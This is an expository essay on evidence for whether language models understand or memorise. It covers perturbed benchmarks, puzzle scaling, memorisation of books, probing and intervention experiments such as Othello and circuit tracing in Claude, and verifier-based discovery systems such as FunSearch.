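To test whether a language model has learned a method or memorised answers, some researchers keep a problem's structure, change its names, numbers or wording, and check whether accuracy falls. A large fall would count against the view that models understand, because it suggests that the earlier success depended on familiar text. A stable score shows that success did not depend on the particular features that changed, though the model could still be relying on a more abstract pattern. Other researchers look for copying directly, by measuring how likely a model is to reproduce a passage word for word.

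### Changing the names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by a team at Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The team turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems that needed the same steps as the originals, and tested 25 models on them. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10, and versions with an irrelevant remark.

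| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size is irrelevant, so the answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Including solved versions of the same problem in the prompt helped some weaker models but not several stronger ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" but imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

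The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than it looks. The original score comes from only 100 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 87% could easily score between 80% and 94%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their result is not statistically significant under the assumptions their critics prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the fall in scores in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

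Extra conditions make a problem longer and harder, so people would probably do worse on those versions too. The tests with irrelevant remarks are the strongest part of the study, because the drops in scores are far too large to be due to chance. But a pupil who subtracts the small kiwis may be able to reason well and assume that every number in a school problem is meant to be used.

Stronger models have since become much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and found that, of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had its performance collapse when the prompt contained distracting material. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording. However, some developers may have trained their models on similar variants since Apple published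 its templates, which would make this robustness weaker evidence of general ability.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about half for two smaller open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). All the models handled substituted words fairly well, and the open-weight models had most trouble with scrambled or oddly arranged text. When the words ran up and down the page in a snaking line, accuracy dropped to 65% for Gemini and about 1% for the open-weight model Qwen3. This layout tests reading at least as much as mathematics, because it splits the text into tokens in an order that is rare in training data.

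### Larger puzzles

Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way, and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the method can apply it to a stack of any height, given enough patience.

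In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, models without long intermediate reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and including the correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

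Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less before answering, although they were well under their token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions the possibility that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish, but token counts alone can't confirm this.

Critics found two faults in the original experiment. First, some versions of the River Crossing puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Second, full answers for the tallest towers would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. A tower of fifteen disks needs 32,767 moves, which would take about 98,000 tokens even at three tokens a move.

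In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and towers of more than 12 disks. They argue that their main result still holds, because the models failed well before either problem arose. With ten disks, for instance, the models usually made their first illegal move within the first 100 or so moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, this contrast is better evidence that the models rely on familiar material than the failure on tall towers is.

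*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program for the 15-disk tower instead of listing the moves. The programs were nearly always correct. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard exercises and probably appear in the training data, comparing the models to a student who uses software in an integration exam. That is a fair objection to treating the program as evidence of reasoning, but a model that can write the program has the method available, in some form, when it fails to list the moves.

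One explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a solver gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 31 moves about 73% of the time (0.99³¹), 255 moves about 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy on long puzzles collapses even though it is no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more careful version of this idea on a ten-disk tower with shuffled labels, which ruled out memorised solutions. The prompt supplied the rule for each move, and accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if random errors were accumulating.

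*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went further and completed the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Software gave the model one step at a time, sampled several answers and accepted one only when it led the others by a set number of votes. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so this success supports the explanation that failures come from slips. It is weaker evidence that a model can keep track of a long plan alone, because the software did that part. Slips explain little of the failure on River Crossing, since a solver with 99% accuracy per move would finish 11 moves about 90% of the time.

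### Defining a concept and applying it

Chen and colleagues, who argue that LLMs have general intelligence, rely on the kinds of test that people accept as evidence about one another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such a test might be good evidence about a person but poor evidence about a model. People misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, so a teacher can find the mistake with one or two questions. If a model can misunderstand a haiku in ways no person would, it might answer those questions correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the legendary fake villages.

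Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but on a scale where 100% means guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

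The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge examples it had written. In about 11% of cases, the judgment disagreed with what the model had set out to write. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, so this problem is not common to all LLMs.

The argument assumes that people don't have the same gap. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, rather than with a human score. This is convincing for rhyme but less so for game theory, where a student may well recite the definition of a Pareto optimum (an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) and then fail to construct one. The psychology examples came from Reddit posts that experts had labelled, and recognising a bias in someone's account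 of a family quarrel is partly a matter of opinion.

When Mancoridis and colleagues applied a stricter test, counting only models that had also classified several examples correctly, performance on further examples improved only modestly. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date. The warning about exams still applies to newer models, unless someone shows that those models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

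### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on questions that are meant to be easy for people. In one, a model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The Google team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. The scores therefore describe performance on known weak spots rather than on everyday requests.

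Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
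| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The second measure magnifies small differences. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries avoid the mistake, so it scores 33% for consistency instead of 83%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its 97.8% would have fallen to about 70% over 16 answers. It scored 92.4% because nearly all its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

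Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged a position or direction in a picture, or miscounted objects. Miscounting overlapping keys, for example, tells us little about whether a model understands text. Only 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise, the mistakes that most suggest a model is repeating a known pattern. These shares are approximate because another language model assigned the causes, though a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

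When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The results still contain some evidence that the models depend on surface details. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. It caused 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together caused 11. The models evidently could solve that kind of problem, but some detail of one version caused models from several companies to fail.

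### Measuring copied text

A model may also pass a test because it has seen the answers. Researchers can check for memorised text most precisely in open-weight models, because they can obtain the probability of every token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. The product is the chance that the model would reproduce those 50 tokens exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

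Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check that good guessing could not reach this threshold, they tested the models on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

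Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. It had at least a 1% chance of reproducing each of the passages that made up 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and at least a 50% chance for 43% of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, passages that met the 1% threshold made up 0.4% of the book. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got the model to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book by searching for the most probable continuation and adding a chapter heading whenever the output would otherwise have ended.

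Such cases are easy to miss in averages, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained these books. Tests with short prompts can also miss memorised text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* counted as memorised when the prompts were 50 tokens long, but nearly 80% did when they were 800 tokens long.

A model can copy some texts and still generalise on others, because pretraining rewards anything that improves prediction. Storing the exact words helps the model predict a famous book that appears many times in the training data. But it doesn't help with a sentence nobody has written yet, and the weights have too little room to store everything, so the model also has to learn patterns that apply to many texts. The *Harry Potter* result therefore doesn't show that a model's other output is copied.

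Memorisation mainly affects how reliable a test score is as evidence of ability. If a model has seen the original GSM8K problems, its success on them is poor evidence of reasoning. Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty.

### Comparing model errors with human ones

Researchers often interpret a model's mistakes by imagining how a person would have done. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, write that they would not expect such variable scores from a grade-school pupil who really understood mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. People's answers also depend on wording. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on questions about values, people gave the same answer to differently worded versions about 85% of the time, while nine models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Reversing the answer options on a question about interest in politics changed people's choices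 by 4.4 percentage points. It changed the choices of three of the models by half a point or less, but those of a Mistral model by 10.6 points. Giving an opinion is different from solving a puzzle, but these results make it hard to treat sensitivity to wording as a sign that a system is not thinking.

Human errors can be slips or settled mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a retest of 70 people on everyday reasoning problems they had got wrong, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces it and then turns right. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first. A fair comparison with a model would require retesting both the people and the model in the same way.

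*Humanity's First Exam* includes no test of people on the variants and no measure of how often a person could get 16 answers right in a row. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. This is below the best models, even though the team had already removed the questions that more than one person in four got wrong. The questions are "easy" in that most people can solve them, but people still make mistakes.

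People and models also found different types of question difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Across types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People also made some mistakes familiar from chatbots. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

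This difference supports the premise behind Mancoridis and colleagues' warning. If models and people fail on different tasks, a question that reveals a person's understanding may reveal much less about a model's. A failure may also reveal less about a model's other abilities. A person who could not count the mugs in a picture would probably struggle seriously with other tasks, but a model that makes this mistake may be excellent at algebra.

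Behavioural tests can locate such weaknesses precisely, as when 15 models failed the same variant, but researchers cannot tell from a score how a model produced its answers. A model that passes every variant might be applying one general rule or thousands of narrower patterns that happen to cover the test. Passing more variants would make the second explanation less likely but would not rule it out, so researchers also need to examine the calculation inside the network.

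## Experiments on what happens inside the network

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes while it processes a text. These numbers, called activations, differ from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights. Researchers can also change any activation and let the calculation continue, which nobody can do with a human brain. It is harder to work out what the activations represent, if anything.

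### Reading a feature and changing it

A feature is a property of the input that a network might represent, such as whether a noun is plural or which piece stands on a square of a game board. To look for one, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the activations alone whether the feature is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by its own number, adds up the results and then adds a constant. If the total is above zero, the probe predicts that the feature is present. Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 3, the probe's numbers are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the constant is −1. The total is 1 − 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the prediction is that the feature is present. Researchers set the probe's numbers using labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

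A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how this could happen. A network that predicts moves in a board game might store only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game during its own training and correctly work out the position from those moves, even though the network itself was not tracking the board.

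Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. They change the activations the probe relies on while the network is running and see whether the output changes to match. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, one activation is 1 when a square holds a black disc, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it holds a white disc. If changing the 1 to −1 makes the network predict moves that are legal only if the disc is white, the network must have been using that number to choose its moves. If the predictions stay the same, the network probably ignores what the probe found.

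### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

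Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". The network was never given the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares were next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

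They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate they found in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The probes did better even on an untrained network, because any network that receives the moves retains some information about them. The non-linear probe's 1.7% error rate is therefore impressive mainly when compared with its 25.4% on the untrained network. But a non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, so it could have worked out some of the board state itself.

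The intervention is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. If its predictions had not changed, the average would have been 2.68. The edits were also tested on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have copied its predictions from a game in its training data. They worked equally well there, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

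Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, so it matters whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" read the whole board almost perfectly. This largely removes the worry that the probes were working out the board themselves, since a linear probe is too simple to work through a game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with several newer and larger language models. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these models had developed strikingly similar internal boards despite their different designs.

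A network trained only on sequences of symbols can therefore build a world model and use it to choose its output. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond Othello, which has 64 squares with three possible states each and a position completely determined by the moves. A newspaper archive only partly determines the state of the world. Even in Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied less on its model of the board in the last few moves of a game. They suggested that simpler rules of thumb are enough when few squares are empty.

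### Good orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler worked out that orbits are ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. It states that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

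Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly. They then retrained it to output the force on a planet, using a limited number of correct answers. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's answers found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was possible to pass the test.

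Vafa and colleagues also ran a retraining test on Othello. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1 and retrained a network on 100 examples. A network that represents board positions should give the same label to two different orders of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, and telling such boards apart matters little for predicting a legal move.

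This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who showed that a network uses a board to choose its moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that it does not necessarily use that board to learn something new. Earlier training on Othello does sometimes help, as when it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the new task of saying which colour had more discs.

The orbit network was not an LLM, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet with ten of the forces filled in, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked for the rest. They repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the answers were poor. All three models had been trained on a great deal of physics, so they probably failed to recognise that a familiar law applied.

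Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit looked more like a set of fuzzy clouds in its internal map, so the network could not measure distance accurately enough to apply an inverse-square law.

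Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They added random noise to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give a planet's location and velocity.

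The Kepler-like networks predicted more accurately than the Newton-like ones, so training for accuracy alone would favour them. This counts against the idea that better prediction always leads to deeper explanation. But an ellipse is still a model of how a planet moves, so a network without Newton's law can have another kind of world model.

The evidence for both kinds of network comes only from probes. Liu and colleagues did not edit the forces or ellipses to see whether the predictions changed, so they showed that the networks contain this information but not that the networks use it. They also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown law would not have.

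### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An LLM has no single board to look for, so researchers need a way to find features without knowing in advance what they are. Individual neurons are a poor guide because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculation using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, and traced which ones strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer. This shows only how the imitation works, so they tested their conclusions by suppressing or boosting the same features in Claude itself.

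In the simplest case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised link between the two cities. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the two-step route and a shortcut.

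The rhyming experiment is more surprising because it suggests that a model that writes one token at a time can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line that ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". They also boosted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time, usually changing the rest of the line to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the features.

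Some features work across languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features each time. They then replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features found using an English prompt, and it produced a synonym in all three languages. In a medical example, a description of a pregnant patient activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, although the description did not name it. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a symptom of that condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead.

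To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got there, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, and nothing made them match its own calculation.

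The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, but it can use them without being told to add. A model that passes every variant of a test could therefore be using something between one general rule and thousands of separate patterns.

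### How a familiar name can lead to a hallucination

When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball". The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user, and that unfamiliar names strengthen them. A well-known name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to reply. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess.

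The same mechanism can go wrong without any intervention. Claude wrongly attributed "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper, to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, although the model had not learned any of his papers well enough to name one. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team.

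This explains an error that the statistical theorems do not explain. The model treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. People make similar mistakes, but the comparison is limited because the model's signal may reflect only how familiar the name is. The finding also counts against Oliver Bown's view that true and false answers come from the same process, because part of the calculation before the choice of token can differ between them.

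The explanation is incomplete. The researchers expected that boosting the "unknown name" features would make the model refuse the question about Jordan, but it did not. They also had to change features far more than an ordinary prompt would, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of the model's calculation. The researchers describe the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a sample of how the model usually works.

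One large gap in the method is that it doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. It therefore misses an important step even in simple tasks. When the model finds the opposite of "small", for example, the "opposite" features seem to work by changing which tokens the model attends to.

The remaining three quarters of prompts could involve orderly mechanisms that the method cannot detect, or many small rules of thumb with no simple description. Nobody yet knows which is more common. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old and was a small model for its time, so these results are weak evidence of how today's best models work.

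### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three grades of understanding, according to the kind of connection a network has made.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affected the model's output. Researchers still disagree about how reliable the tools for finding such features are, since some apparent features may be statistical accidents.

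State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts. The network stores fixed facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, in its weights. Other facts, such as the colours of the discs in a game of Othello, change as the network processes its input.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact rule. The clearest sign of it is "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. A researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. During grokking, the network usually becomes simpler inside, as one would expect if a rule had replaced many separate facts.

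On this scale, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits lacks principled understanding of gravity, despite its excellent predictions. Claude's method of adding numbers is harder to place, because it combines a memorised table with a general way of using it. The scale's main advantage is that one model can receive different grades for different tasks, so nobody has to decide whether the model as a whole understands.

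Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that the Othello board may be in the network only in the sense that jet streams are in a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in the model's output even though the model has no variable for them, but nobody would say that it understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network stores the board in a simple form that linear probes can read, that the internal arrangement of the squares resembles the real board, and that editing this stored board changes the network's moves.

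The resemblance is the weakest of these points. Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of it in an untrained network, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the trained network uses it. The editing experiments are the best evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board, but they don't fully answer the objection either. An intervention can establish that a system uses a representation without establishing that it understands. For example, changing the winds in a climate model changes its forecast, but this doesn't show that the model understands the weather.

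### What this means for the parrot description

The Othello network built a model of the board from lists of moves, and its predictions depended on that model. Bender, Gebru and colleagues' 2021 claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is therefore wrong as a general statement about networks trained on sequences of symbols. The evidence about LLMs is less complete but supports the same conclusion. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the capital it named changed.

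The experiment doesn't refute a narrower version of the claim. The Othello network would have learned the same thing from games played on paper or generated by a computer, without any physical board. Its internal board has the right structure, but the experiment doesn't show what connects it to one real board rather than another. This matters only if meaning requires a link to particular things.

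None of these experiments tested the claim that a model has no communicative intent. The planned rhyme comes closest, because an internal representation of a future word guided the words before it. But planning to end a line with "rabbit" is different from wanting to tell someone something. The researchers also did not look for a representation of the reader's beliefs, which Bender and her colleagues say models lack too.

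The mechanisms are uneven, so both critics and defenders can find support in them. A critic can cite the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the orbit network's nonsensical laws and the Othello network's weaker use of its board near the end of a game. Vafa and colleagues also cite two studies that describe networks' methods for Othello and arithmetic as "bags of heuristics". A defender can reply that people use shortcuts too, and that a mere parrot would have no internal board for researchers to edit. Together, these examples suggest that a model can have a coherent picture of some things without applying a single coherent picture of the world to everything.

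The unevenness also affects how far people can trust an answer. A correct answer may come from a mechanism that will work on the next question or from a shortcut that will not, and it can look the same either way. The model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to which one it used, as its account of adding 36 and 59 shows.

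## Discoveries made with language models

An unreliable process can still produce valuable answers if someone can check them. This is the basis of the discovery-engine account, in which a model generates many candidates and only those that pass a test are kept. The account doesn't depend on whether the model understands its candidates, but it does imply that models should do best where tests are strict and easy to run. Results since 2023 mostly fit this prediction.

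### How good the checker has to be

Suppose each candidate answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The probability that 5,000 candidates include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A perfect checker rejects all the wrong answers, leaving an average of five right ones.

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 50 wrong answers along with the five right ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

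| Wrong candidates that pass | Wrong survivors | Right survivors | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Generating more candidates does not improve these shares, because both kinds of survivor increase in proportion. A second check with the same 1% error rate would reduce the 50 wrong survivors to about 0.5, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same errors.

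The quality of the model's candidates matters too. If one candidate in a million were right, 5,000 candidates would include a right one only about 0.5% of the time. Most systems of this kind show the model its best attempts so far and ask it to improve them, so that later candidates are more likely to be right.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that Lin cites, was an early success for this method. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Google DeepMind (2023) described the aim as building only on a model's "very best ideas".

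One of the problems was to find large cap sets. These are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points form a line (lines can wrap around the edges). The model rewrote a short function that decides which points to add first. The evaluator ran each version and scored it by the size of the set it built. The software stored the best functions in a database and put some of them in the next prompt. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

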